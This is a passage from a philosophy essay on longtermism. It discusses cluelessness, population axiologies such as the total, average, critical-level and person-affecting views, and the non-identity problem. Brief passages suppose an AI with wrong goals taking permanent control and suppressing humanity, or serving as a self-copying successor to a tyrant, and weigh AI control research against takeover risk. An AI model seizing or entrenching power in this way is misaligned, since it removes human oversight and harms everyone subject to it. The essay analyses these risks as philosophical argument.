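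Whether a consideration counts as small depends on the width of the range. If the clueless model allowed only values from −*v* to *v*, averaging it with 2*v* would give a range from 0.5*v* to 1.5*v*, and Chappell's argument would succeed. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives deliberately made-up figures for research on controlling AI systems. The research might lower the chance that hostile AI permanently takes over by two percentage points, or raise it by one, for instance by making companies complacent. If we apply that range to survival in the time of perils model, the research is worth anything from −100*v* to 200*v*. With a later risk of 10⁻⁸, the range runs from −1 million *v* to 2 million *v*. A larger future widens the range in both directions, so we can't tell from the future's size whether the research helps.

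Greaves and MacAskill doubt that the range is so wide. They think no reasonable set of credences includes one on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. They are less confident of this than of the same claim about a single precise credence. DiGiovanni thinks they underrate the chance of making things worse. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how often safety research speeds up the development of dangerous systems, and few of the relevant facts are known.

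### Possibilities nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni's main reason for a wide range is *unawareness*, the possibility that the effects that matter most are ones nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the worry with a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have overlooked the value of science and backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence. They offer three replies. First, failing to think of a detail is like lacking any other piece of information, and a choice can be rational without it. Second, we can group the possibilities we have missed into a catch-all and give it a probability and a value. Third, overlooking a better option doesn't make the options we know about any worse.

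The third reply does not answer the objection, which is about unforeseen harms from the options we know. Against the other two, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that under ordinary uncertainty we can specify the outcomes we are weighing, whereas any value we give to the catch-all is arbitrary. We also cannot assume that the good and bad possibilities in the catch-all balance out. The possibilities that come to mind may be a biased sample, since people who like taking action may more readily notice reasons for it. Each new possibility we discover should also change what we expect of those we haven't discovered.

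If cluelessness is right, expected consequences do not favour either AI safety or malaria nets over the other. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compared the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-a-Wish, a charity for sick children. He argued that on imprecise credences it may be that neither is better in the long run, because saving lives could affect population growth, wild animals, technology and extinction risk. DiGiovanni would choose on other moral grounds, such as a duty to work against atrocities happening now.

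Richard Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, finds this too sceptical, arguing that a very hard question may still be possible to answer reasonably. The evidence may support one credence best even if we don't know how to arrive at a precise one. Chappell thinks we can reasonably expect that starting a nuclear war would be bad overall, and that this claim is more secure than the premises of DiGiovanni's argument. Chappell also proposes that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects. One commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard" who thinks nuclear war would be good on balance because the survivors might be more peaceful, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell over Anti-Richard. Chappell replied that no procedure can settle this, and that the same is true of trusting the past as a guide to the future.

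The nuclear war example counts against the broadest form of cluelessness, on which no act is ever better than another in its total consequences. But nuclear war is an extreme case. Someone's estimates of its total value could all be negative, while their estimates for a disputed AI policy project range from negative to positive. Longtermists need to judge cases like the AI project far more often than cases like nuclear war.

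Chappell also appeals to an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose that a holiday in the Alps and a holiday by the sea are so different that neither is better, and that adding $20 to one doesn't change this. The tickets for the two holidays are in separate sealed bags. You don't know which ticket is in which bag, but the right-hand bag also holds $20. It seems rational to take that bag, even though you would have no preference if you saw what was in both. A small bonus can therefore be a reason to choose one prospect over another even when it wouldn't settle a choice between known outcomes. DiGiovanni answers that such principles don't establish which act has the better expected consequences. The cases also differ, because our evidence about the two bags is the same apart from the money, as it is for the unknown effects of two shopping trips, while the arguments for and against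 an AI pause don't match in this way.

In August 2026 a competition on the Effective Altruism Forum drew 76 essays against DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the philosopher Elliott Thornley won first place, but the judges withheld the largest prize, of up to $50,000. Because DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges, the result is better evidence of how far apart the sides remain than of who is right.

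### Preferring known odds

*Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for gambles with known odds over gambles with unknown odds. If one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds red and black in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are given. Someone with this preference might favour bed nets, whose effects researchers have measured, over projects whose chances of success are guesswork.

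Greaves and MacAskill reply that ambiguity aversion is irrational, and that it would not favour bed nets anyway. An altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world goes, not in how much difference she makes. Suppose she will already receive $100 if a red ball is drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. Adding a $100 bet on black from the same urn guarantees her $100, even though the odds of that bet alone are unknown. Extinction risk is already highly ambiguous, with published estimates running from about 1% to 50%, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think pandemic preparedness makes it more so. This is convincing for measures that clearly make people safer. But a project that might itself create a new danger could also make how the world goes more ambiguous.

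### Argued and assumed probabilities

An argued probability comes from evidence that could have turned out differently. The 1-in-150-million figure for a large asteroid strike, for example, would have been higher if astronomers had found more asteroids on dangerous paths. Bentham's Bulldog considers odds of one in a trillion for a future in which each fixed addition of energy doubles the number of happy minds, but bases the figure on no fact about energy or minds. The figure could have stayed the same if the scenario had included a thousand times as many minds. Chappell uses 1% as an illustration, and Schwitzgebel's 1% was a concession to critics. Thorstad's low figures are no better supported. On Reflective Altruism, he says he could happily put the probability of the time of carols below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. That is also a gut reaction, though little depends on it.

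A simple way to check a probability is to apply the same reasoning to the opposite hypothesis. If the only reason to give a safe and flourishing future 1% is that we can't rule it out, then a lasting tyranny should get 1% for the same reason. Splitting a hypothesis into steps also helps, because a critic can then dispute one step, such as the chance that risk stays low for a million years, without arguing about the overall probability.

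Thorstad asks for direct arguments that the danger will pass, and a well-supported mechanism for a large and lasting fall in risk would be one. Chappell's estimate should fall if the most favourable scenarios turned out to be physically impossible, or if a disastrous future proved as credible as a good one and the same project affected both about equally. Evidence that safety work often backfires would count against Greaves and MacAskill. Evidence that people's judgements about total consequences do better than chance might change DiGiovanni's mind. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where later discoveries have often overturned earlier conclusions. Superforecasters' good record on geopolitics is not enough, since nobody has yet been able to check a forecast about the far future.

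## Valuing extinction under different population ethics

Even if a project is certain to lower the risk of extinction and later dangers are small, its value depends on whether it matters that people who could have lived never do. Their absence is an astronomical loss on some population axiologies, a modest loss or none on others, and a gain on a few.

We can compare these views using one example. About 1.2 × 10¹¹ people have lived so far, including everyone alive today. Suppose each has a lifetime welfare of 10, on a scale where lives below zero are not worth living. If humanity survives, another 10¹⁴ people will live, each with a welfare of 12. If humanity goes extinct, it does so because people stop having children, so nobody dies early and nobody alive is worse off. The two outcomes then differ only in whether the future people exist.

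### Adding lives up or averaging them

On the total view, survival adds 10¹⁴ × 12 = 1.2 × 10¹⁵ units of welfare, a thousand times the welfare of everyone who has lived so far. Doubling the number of future people would double the gain. An attraction of the view is that the welfare of people whom a choice can't affect makes no difference to the comparison. For example, whether it would be good for more people to live doesn't depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

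The main drawback of the total view is that it implies what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*. For any population of very happy people, some larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. For example, 1.3 × 10¹⁷ people with a welfare of 0.01 each would be better than 10¹⁴ people with a welfare of 12 each. The introductory essay *Population Ethics* notes that almost everyone accepts trading some quality of life for more people, since a world of eight billion people seems better than a world with one slightly happier person. Many still think the total view accepts too much of this trade.

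*Critical-level views* subtract a fixed amount *c* from each person's welfare before adding up, so a life improves the world only if its welfare is above *c*. Survival is then worth

$$10^{14} \times (12 - c).$$

Survival is a gain of 7 × 10¹⁴ if the critical level *c* is 5, but a loss of 10¹⁴ if *c* is 13, even though everyone in that future would be glad to be alive. The stakes are enormous either way. They would shrink to one unit for each of the eight billion people now alive only if *c* were within 0.0001 of 12.

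A positive critical level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because lives at 0.01 make the world worse. But it also implies that enough mildly good lives are worse than a population in misery. If *c* is 5, thirty million people at 1 are worse than a million people at −100. Philosophers call this the *Sadistic Conclusion*, and many find it harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion.

On the *average view*, the value of an outcome is its total welfare divided by the number of people who ever live. Extinction leaves the average at 10 and survival raises it to almost 12, so survival is also better on this view, but only because future people are happier than past people. If their welfare were 9, survival would lower the average to about 9, and extinction would be better. The number of future people hardly matters, because even 10¹⁸ people at 12 can't raise the average above 12.

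The average view implies neither the Repugnant nor the Sadistic Conclusion as stated, but it has a similar problem when we add people to an existing population. If everyone else has a welfare level of 10, adding a thousand people at 9 lowers the average more than adding one person at −100.

*Variable-value views*, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced, are a compromise. They multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises almost proportionally at first and then levels off. Suppose the function is *n*/(1 + *n*/10¹²), which never exceeds 10¹². Survival is then about eleven times as good as extinction, compared with a thousand times as good on the total view. A higher ceiling would bring the result closer to the total view, and the theory doesn't specify what the ceiling should be.

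The table gives the change in value from survival. The rows use different units, so only their signs are comparable.

| View | Future people at 12 | Future people at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | +1.2 × 10¹⁵ | +9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Critical level of 5 | +7 × 10¹⁴ | +4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Critical level of 13 | −10¹⁴ | −4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Average | +2 | −1 |
| Variable value, ceiling 10¹² | +1.1 × 10¹³ | +7.8 × 10¹² |

We can compare the stakes on different views by asking how much welfare present people should give up for a safer future. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% and a project would cut it to 49%. On the total view, the project would be worth a loss of 1,500 units of welfare for each of the eight billion people alive, far more than the 10 units each of them has. On the average view, it would be worth a loss of only 0.6 units each.

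### What animals and aliens do to the average

These figures count only humans. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) argue that the average view must count every being that has welfare, including animals that died long ago and any aliens. Most of these beings form a *background population*, whose size and welfare don't depend on our choices.

Suppose that *F* future people with average welfare *f* join a background population of *Z* beings with average welfare *z*. The average rises by

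$$\frac{F(f-z)}{Z+F}.$$

When *Z* is much larger than *F*, the denominator is almost the same for every option. The ranking then depends on *F*(*f* − *z*), which is the formula a critical-level view uses when its critical level is the background average. This is Tarsney and Thomas's central result, and they prove that it also holds for variable-value views. Many egalitarian views likewise come to resemble additive views that give extra weight to the worse off.

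The background population seems to be large. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. They think the average welfare of these animals is probably close to zero, since most die young, and perhaps negative.

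If we add 10²⁰ animals with zero welfare to the running example, the average view behaves almost exactly like the total view. Cutting the risk from 50% to 49% is again worth 1,500 units per living person. A future with average welfare of 9 no longer counts against survival, because 9 is above the animals' average of zero.

Tarsney and Thomas's illustration has 10¹⁰ present people at welfare 1, 10¹⁷ possible future people at welfare 2, and an even chance of extinction. On the average view, with no background population, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 0.02 units of welfare per present person. With 10¹³ background beings at welfare zero, it is worth 40 units, and with 10²⁰ it is worth 200,000, the same as on the matching critical-level view. Tarsney and Thomas get the 10¹³ figure by weighting past mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so even someone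 who thinks a mouse counts for very little would value the reduction at far more than the present generation could give up.

The result also depends on how the average view deals with risk. Tarsney and Thomas rank prospects by their expected average, which gives survival much more weight when extinction is unlikely. Present people will almost certainly be a tiny fraction of everyone who ever lives, so changes in their welfare barely affect the expected average. In the running example without animals, cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.09% is worth 1.4 units per living person, compared with 15 on the total view. Some philosophers prefer to divide expected total welfare by the expected number of people, which makes the same cut worth only 0.003 units per living person.

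Defenders of the average view could exclude the past by counting only beings whom our choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better, and that it puts people with the same values in conflict. In their example, Alice must create either one person at welfare 0, who lives and dies before Bob acts, or one person at −1, who lives later. Bob will then add either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Alice creates the person at 0, Bob ignores that finished life and adds the one person at 6, which leaves Alice with an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob still counts that life, so he gets a higher average by adding the three people at 5, and Alice's average is 3.5. She therefore creates the bad life, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

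The weak point for longtermists is that, on the average view, the value of human survival depends on the welfare of the background population. If that population consists mainly of advanced alien civilisations, nobody knows how happy it is. If enough aliens have a welfare of 20, adding 10¹⁴ humans at 12 would lower the average and make the world worse. This dependence on the happiness of beings we will never meet is odd, and it seems a better reason to doubt the average view than to doubt that survival matters.

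### When nobody is worse off

On a person-affecting view, extinction in the running example is not worse than survival, because it is worse for nobody. This holds even with 10⁴⁵ future people. The view is attractive because it ties morality to people who can gain or lose. Taken strictly, though, it implies that creating a child who will feel only agony does not make the world worse, since the child would not otherwise have been better off.

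Most people with person-affecting sympathies hold the *procreation asymmetry*. Jan Narveson's slogan for it, from the 1970s, is that we should make people happy but need not make happy people. Jeff McMahan gave it its name. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, says that when nobody else is affected, we ought not to create people who would certainly have bad lives, and we may but need not create people who would certainly have good lives. In a talk on the paper, Thomas explains the usual motive. Someone we create with a bad life has a complaint against us, but if we don't create a happy person, nobody exists to complain. Johann Frick, who also defends the asymmetry, compares it to promising. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them.

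If everyone in the future has a welfare of 12, the asymmetry implies that either outcome is permissible. But a real future would contain some bad lives. If one person in a thousand had a welfare of −5, survival would bring 10¹¹ bad lives. The philosopher Nils Holtug has argued that the asymmetry then favours extinction, because it counts the misery against survival but doesn't count the happiness in its favour.

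Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, thinks this argument fails because it assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. Write (5, –) for an outcome where one person has welfare 5 and a second never exists. By the asymmetry, (5, 1) is not worse than (5, –), since it only adds a life worth living. And (4, 4) is better than (5, 1), because the same two people exist with more total welfare, shared equally. So (4, 4) can't be worse than (5, –), which means that adding the second life has cancelled the first person's loss of one unit. John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels other changes in value.

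Added good lives can cancel added bad ones in the same way, as the outcomes (5, –, –), (5, 1, 1) and (5, −1, 5) show. The third outcome is plausibly better than the second, because one person gains 4 and another loses only 2. The second is not worse than the first, so the third is not worse than the first either, even though it adds a life not worth living. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can therefore deny that a few miserable lives make extinction preferable.

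Broome sees greediness as a reason to reject neutrality altogether. Steele (2022) instead concludes that neutrality doesn't avoid demanding forms of longtermism. If added lives can cancel losses, enough of them can offset even an extreme deterioration in the lives of people alive now. Neutrality doesn't require us to sacrifice present people's welfare in this way, but it can stop us from calling the result worse.

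### The asymmetry when outcomes are uncertain

As Greaves and MacAskill point out, the usual statements of person-affecting views don't cover risk, yet all anyone can do about extinction is change its probability. Thomas tries to extend these views to risk, starting with an approach that fails, on which we should minimise the expected harm to the people we create. Suppose that creating Eve gives her a welfare of 100 if a coin lands heads or tails and −1 if it lands on its edge. Creating her involves a little expected harm and not creating her involves none, so we ought not to create her. Since anyone might turn out to have a bad life, the rule forbids having children at all.

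Thomas's remedy uses a distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. A good life that we could create never requires us to create it, but it can justify accepting some risk or cost. In the simplest version, the strength of the case for one option over another is

$$(\Delta N + \Delta B)\ \text{offset by}\ \Delta G.$$

Here Δ*N* is the difference in expected welfare for people who exist either way. Δ*B* and Δ*G* are the differences in expected welfare from the bad and good lives, respectively, of people who exist under only one option. "Offset" means that Δ*G* can shrink the sum in brackets to zero but can't reverse its sign.

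Suppose securing the 10¹⁴ future lives would take one unit from each of the eight billion people alive. Then Δ*N* is −8 × 10⁹, Δ*B* is zero and Δ*G* is 1.2 × 10¹⁵. The good lives cancel this loss, so we may secure them or not. Thomas calls a view of this kind *soft*. On a *hard* view, good lives can make up for bad lives but not for losses to people who exist anyway, so it would be wrong to impose this loss on present people.

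Thomas then compares three options for a future that might hold 10²⁰ people. The first is to do nothing, which will probably lead to a great future but has small, equal chances of leading to extinction or to a "drab" future, where lives are on average barely worth living. The second replaces the chance of extinction with an additional chance of a great future, and the third does the same with the chance of a drab future. The second and third options require the same sacrifice from present people and have the same expected total welfare, which is higher than if we do nothing.

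Thomas applies four theories, a soft and a hard version of each of two views about acts that change who will exist. None of them requires us to prevent extinction. The soft theories permit it, and the hard theories forbid it. More surprisingly, all four rule out doing nothing, because each favours improving the drab future. (Thomas mentions another way to build one of the hard theories, on which doing nothing would be required, but tentatively rejects it.)

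This assumes that the drab future contains bad lives whose expected disvalue exceeds the loss to present people. With 10²⁰ people, that holds even if only a tiny fraction of lives are bad. If every life in the drab future were worth living, some of the four theories would no longer rule out doing nothing. Thomas also assumes that we should maximise expected total welfare when no people or only the same people are involved. Under these assumptions, the asymmetry removes any duty to bring about a vast future but leaves strong reasons to prevent a vast amount of misery.

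### Suffering, and whether the future will be good

*Negative utilitarians* count only suffering. Suppose each future life at 12 contains 15 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. On this view, survival adds 3 × 10¹⁴ units of suffering, which the happiness cannot offset. The view draws on Karl Popper's idea that pain calls for a response in a way that a mere lack of pleasure does not. The best-known objection comes from the philosopher R. N. Smart, who argued in 1958 that a negative utilitarian should welcome a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly.

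Mogensen, drawing on Simon Knutsson, notes that Smart's argument leaves out other animals. If a pandemic killed every human, most animals would live on, and their suffering might rise or fall. Negative utilitarianism therefore favours an end to all sentient life more clearly than it favours human extinction. Knutsson takes seriously the idea that an empty world could be better than a populated one, but he rejects violence and thinks it fine to argue peacefully that people should stop having children. Mogensen reports that few philosophers today take negative utilitarianism seriously, though many accept weaker views that give suffering extra weight.

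David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that coming into existence is always a harm. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it. On this view, it is better never to live than to have a life with 5 units of bliss followed by 1 unit of mild suffering, because never living avoids the suffering and the missing bliss is no loss. All 10¹⁴ future people would then be harmed by existing, despite their welfare of 12. Mogensen objects, as with Holtug's argument, that even if the missing bliss is neutral, the suffering doesn't necessarily determine whether the life as a whole is worse than nothing.

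Someone who rejects these theories can still think that the future will be bad. Parfit wrote in his last years that our descendants "might" make the future very good, and Mogensen points out that this is much weaker than "will". The philosopher Todd May thinks we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because humans torment so many animals and will probably go on doing so. On the total view, whether he is right depends on the sum of human and animal welfare. If each future human had a welfare of 12 but brought 200 farmed animals into the world at −0.1 each, the animals' combined −20 would outweigh the human's 12. Digital minds could shift the balance much further in either direction, since people could copy them easily and might treat them as tools.

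A larger future magnifies the value of survival, whether that value is positive or negative. Suppose the 10¹⁴ people each have a welfare level of 12 if things go well and −12 if they go badly. The expected value of survival is then 2.4 × 10¹³ if the chance of things going well is 51%, and −2.4 × 10¹³ if it is 49%. Someone whose evidence supports anything from 40% to 60% can't say whether preventing extinction does good or harm. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we seem to be ignorant in this way about the future's net value, and finds that a strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities.

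Adding more future people does not address the worry that their lives may not be good. A longtermist needs grounds for expecting good lives, for instance that people generally try to avoid suffering and will have better means of doing so. This is some evidence about human lives, but weaker evidence about the lives of animals and digital minds, who have little or no say in how people treat them.

### Reasons to survive besides happiness

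Many people who don't feel moved to create happy people would still mourn the end of humanity. Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that he wanted the human adventure to continue, though he didn't think this would benefit the people who might otherwise never live. Frick holds that humanity is valuable in itself and that this gives us reason to sustain it, much as we might preserve a language or a species. Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what gives our lives meaning, such as research or teaching, depends on our confidence that others will come after us. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, says Scheffler also believes we have reasons to protect the future that don't depend on our own attachments.

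These ideas make extinction bad without making it astronomically bad. Suppose humanity's survival has a fixed value, equal to saving some number of lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻⁵, and the same money spent on bednets saves 250,000 lives. For the AI safety spending to do as much good, survival would have to be worth 25 billion lives. Counting the deaths of the eight billion people now alive as well lowers that to 17 billion. A person could believe that, but would need an argument for the number that doesn't rely on the size of the future.

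If the value of survival grows with how long civilisation lasts, the stakes become large again. A future of a million years contains 10,000 centuries, so each century of civilisation would need to be worth only 2.5 million lives to reach the same 25 billion. The number of people living in each century would make no difference.

Most of the reasons above seem limited in some way. Scheffler's concern for meaning depends on the lives of people who exist now, and there are only eight billion of them. It also seems to need only some future generations, not a billion years of them. The value of completing what humanity has begun runs out once people complete it. Frick's value might last as long as humanity does, but a larger population doesn't obviously give us more humanity to preserve. As Mogensen observes, those who want to conserve humanity will ask whether our descendants still resemble us.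 The largest imagined futures, full of strange digital minds, may therefore not count as survival.

Anyone who combines such values with the asymmetry faces a further problem. Greedy neutrality can cancel good things as well as bad ones. Compare the outcomes (5, –), (6, 1) and (5, 5). (5, 5) is better than (6, 1), since it has more welfare and shares it equally. By neutrality, (5, 5) is not better than (5, –). So (6, 1) can't be better than (5, –) either, although the first person gains a unit of welfare and the added life is worth living. Mogensen warns that if neutral lives can cancel that gain, they might also cancel whatever else is good about humanity's survival.

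In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener argues against the strongest forms of longtermism. He claims that caring as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He still thinks it plausible that we should do much more for the far future than we do now.

### Whether longtermists value people or only their happiness

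Critics such as Setiya and Crary object to the idea that an extra happy life makes the world better. They suspect that longtermists treat people as containers for as much happiness as possible. Bramble develops the charge by imagining an asteroid that will destroy the Earth in 200 years. If longtermists cared only about making things better for the trillions of people to come, they would stop worrying once they learned that those people will never exist. Instead they would want to stop the asteroid so that those people do exist. Bramble concludes that longtermists' basic aim is to populate the distant future.

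Bramble uses two cases to argue that such an aim has no value in itself. In one, humanity reaches a perfect society after many thousands of years, with nothing left to discover or achieve. Everyone is content, and all agree to have no more children. In the other, you could wave a wand and create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe that nobody will ever visit. Bramble sees nothing to regret in the peaceful ending and nothing bad in choosing not to create the beings. He thinks extinction today, unlike the peaceful ending, would be deeply sad because it would cut short human progress, but that longtermists mistake this sadness for badness.

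The total view implies that both choices forgo an immense good, and many readers will agree with Bramble about the cases. But the perfect society changes several things at once. Everyone there wants the ending, and we may be unwilling to criticise a free and unanimous decision about having children. Similarly, we can think that nobody has a duty to wave the wand and still think that the universe would be better with the happy beings in it.

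Bramble's position also has a serious drawback. He agrees with longtermists that if creating a miserable being makes the world worse, creating a happy one should make it better, so he denies both. He argues that someone who waves a wand to create a being in lifelong agony does nothing intrinsically bad but shows a dreadful character. This seems to get the explanation backwards, since the natural reason to think badly of such a person is that the agony is bad. If a natural process with no one behind it were about to produce a trillion beings in agony, Bramble could say that a decent person would want to stop it, but not that stopping it would prevent the world from becoming worse.

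Longtermists can also answer the container charge directly. Parfit suggested that existence can be good for a person even if it is not *better* for them than never existing. On that account, we value the happy life for the sake of the person who lives it. McMahan accepts that such benefits exist but doubts that they give us a reason to create anyone.

A different reply is an attempted proof that adding a happy person is good, based on the same three outcomes that posed a problem for neutrality. Moving from (5, –) to (6, 1) benefits the person who already exists and adds someone with a life worth living, so it looks like an improvement. Moving from (6, 1) to (5, 5) raises total welfare and distributes it equally. If both steps are improvements, then (5, 5) is better than (5, –), and the only difference between those two outcomes is one extra happy person.

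Someone who thinks that new happy lives are neutral has to reject one of the steps or deny that together they establish the conclusion. Rejecting the first step means that a gain for an existing person, together with a new life worth living, may not make things better. Rejecting the second means preferring less welfare and more inequality among the same people. Thomas accepts that "better than" is transitive but denies that "ought to be chosen over" is. On his view, we ought to choose (6, 1) over (5, –) and (5, 5) over (6, 1), but if the only options are (5, –) and (5, 5), we may choose either.

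## Comparing better lives for future people with benefits now

Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can still care how well future people live. If humanity survives, vast numbers of people will exist whatever we do now, and some of our choices may affect whether their lives go well. Longtermists therefore have an argument that does not depend on extinction being bad.

### Lasting states other than extinction

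Extinction is one of the lasting states that Greaves and MacAskill describe, and artificial superintelligence might cause others. An AI system with the wrong goals might take control and permanently suppress humanity. Or an authoritarian country might develop superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. AI police could then prevent rebellions, and an AI army would remove the danger of a coup. Before dying, the country's ruler could hand power to an AI system with the same goals. That system would never age and could copy itself indefinitely.

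These futures could be very large. A ruler of either kind would have reasons to acquire resources, settle other star systems and keep a big workforce, which might consist largely of digital minds.

To see what is at stake, use the previous section's welfare scale and suppose that 10¹⁴ people will live either way. They have a welfare of 12 each in a free society and 2 each under a lasting tyranny. Let the risk of the tyranny be 0.01%, a tenth of Greaves and MacAskill's figure for an AI catastrophe, and let $1 billion remove 1% of it. The spending is then worth

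$$10^{14} \times (12-2) \times 10^{-6} = 10^{9}$$

units of welfare. The same money spent on bednets saves 250,000 lives, or 2.5 million units at 10 units per life, so preventing the tyranny does 400 times as much good. The population is the same in both futures, so the result doesn't depend on whether extra lives make the world better. It also doesn't depend on the future being good, because the answer is the same if people would have a welfare of −2 in the free society and −12 under the tyranny.

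In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which we survive may matter about as much as making survival more likely. Let *S* be the chance that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, and let *F* be the expected value of the future if we do, as a share of the best future we could feasibly achieve. Removing all the remaining risk would add (1 − *S*)*F*, and making every surviving future as good as possible would add *S*(1 − *F*). If *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, which is close to what MacAskill believes, the gains are 2% and 72% of the value of the best feasible future, so the second is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. If *S* is 99% and *F* is 1%, the second gain is 9,801 times as large as the first.

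These ratios compare whole problems and do not show how much of either problem anyone can solve. MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection and claims only that the two kinds of work deserve roughly similar priority. His suggestions include preventing a small group from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values as well as obedience, and deciding what rights digital beings should have. Greaves and Tarsney point out that existential catastrophes have a clear mechanism that makes them last, while most other ways of helping the far future depend on speculation about very long causal chains. An AI-enforced tyranny would have such a mechanism if AI systems can preserve a ruler's goals for that long, but a general improvement in moral values may not have one.

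Part of MacAskill's gap may also come from the number of lives rather than their quality, and that part can't support this argument. On the total view, a future with a tenth as many people is a tenth as good if everyone is equally happy, so a smaller population alone could make *F* low.

### Different choices, different people

All these comparisons leave out who the future people are. If even a shopping trip can change which child a stranger conceives, a policy with widespread effects will change far more conceptions. After a few centuries, almost nobody alive would have existed under the alternative policy.

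Parfit's standard example is *Depletion*, from *Reasons and Persons*. A community can use up resources or conserve them. Using them up makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. Suppose the people in those worse centuries still have lives worth living. These people would never have been born if the community had conserved the resources, so depletion isn't worse for them. This is the *non-identity problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* applies the same reasoning to climate change, where large-scale action today probably makes no particular future person better off.

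Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, separates two kinds of person-affecting view. On a *narrow* view, the kind discussed so far, an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for nobody. Depletion is then no worse than conservation, at least in its effects on the later centuries. On a *wide* view, an outcome is in one way worse than another if the people in it benefit less than the people in the other would have, even if they are different people. This view treats being brought into a good life as a benefit. The later people in Depletion get a smaller benefit than others would have received under conservation, so depletion is worse.

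Parfit's case for the wide view starts with Clare, who can conceive a child now who will live to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait, although conceiving now would be worse for no one. But the wide view also counts creating additional happy people as a benefit, which many critics of longtermism reject. They could instead adopt a principle that Parfit proposed in 1984, which applies only when the same number of people will exist either way. It says that an outcome is worse if the people who exist have a lower quality of life than those who would otherwise have existed. This implies that Clare should wait and that the tyranny in the example above would be worse.

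A compromise, which Parfit calls the *Two-Tier View*, is to count the benefits of coming into existence but give them less weight than benefits to people who exist either way. Parfit objects to this view by describing three possible outcomes, in which the numbers are ages at death.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| C | never exists | 60 | 80 |

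Only Tom exists in both A and B, and he lives longer in B. For similar reasons, C is better than B for Harry, and A is better than C for Dick. If benefits to people who exist in both outcomes decide which outcome is better, B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. The Two-Tier View implies the same cycle. Dick would live twenty years longer in A than Harry would in B, but on this view Tom's extra twenty years in B outweigh that difference. Parfit thinks the three outcomes are equally good.

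The philosopher Larry Temkin suggested that the ranking of A and B might depend on whether C is also available. Parfit replied that C's availability can affect what we ought to do, but not how good an outcome is.

Another of Parfit's examples has three outcomes. In the first, Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50. In the second, Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25. In the third, Ruth lives to 30 and Jill to 10. The change from the first to the second benefits Kate, the only person who exists in both, and the change from the second to the third likewise benefits Ruth. Meanwhile, the total falls from 120 years of life to 85 and then to 40. On a narrow view that considers only who gains and who loses, both changes are improvements.

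### A great present or a great future

Wilkinson asks what someone has to believe to reject this kind of longtermism no matter how large the future is. He compares two outcomes. In *Great Present, Okay Future* (GPOF), everyone alive now has a great life, and a much larger number of future people have lives that are okay, though still worth living. In *Okay Present, Great Future* (OPGF), the same present people have okay lives, and an entirely different set of future people have great ones.

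GPOF is better for everyone alive now and worse for nobody, so on a narrow view it can't be worse than OPGF. Wilkinson argues against critics who hold that OPGF is never better, whatever the numbers, by showing that their position conflicts with three sets of principles.

He begins with *Average-Total-Equality Dominance*, the principle that an outcome is better if it has higher total welfare, higher average welfare and less variation in welfare between people. Suppose that a great life has a welfare of 10 and an okay life has a welfare of 1. Both outcomes have ten present people, with 1,000 future people in GPOF and 2,000 in OPGF.

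| Outcome | Total | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPOF | 1,100 | 1.09 | 0.79 |
| OPGF | 20,010 | 9.96 | 0.40 |

OPGF does better on all three measures, so the critic has to reject the principle. With 1,000 future people in each outcome, the variances would be equal and the principle would not rank the outcomes. Wilkinson does not put much weight on this result, because some serious theories already reject the principle. One is total prioritarianism, which adds up welfare after giving extra weight to the worse off, so a single terrible life can outweigh improvements in the total, the average and the variance. But total prioritarianism still ranks OPGF above GPOF here, so it doesn't help the critic.

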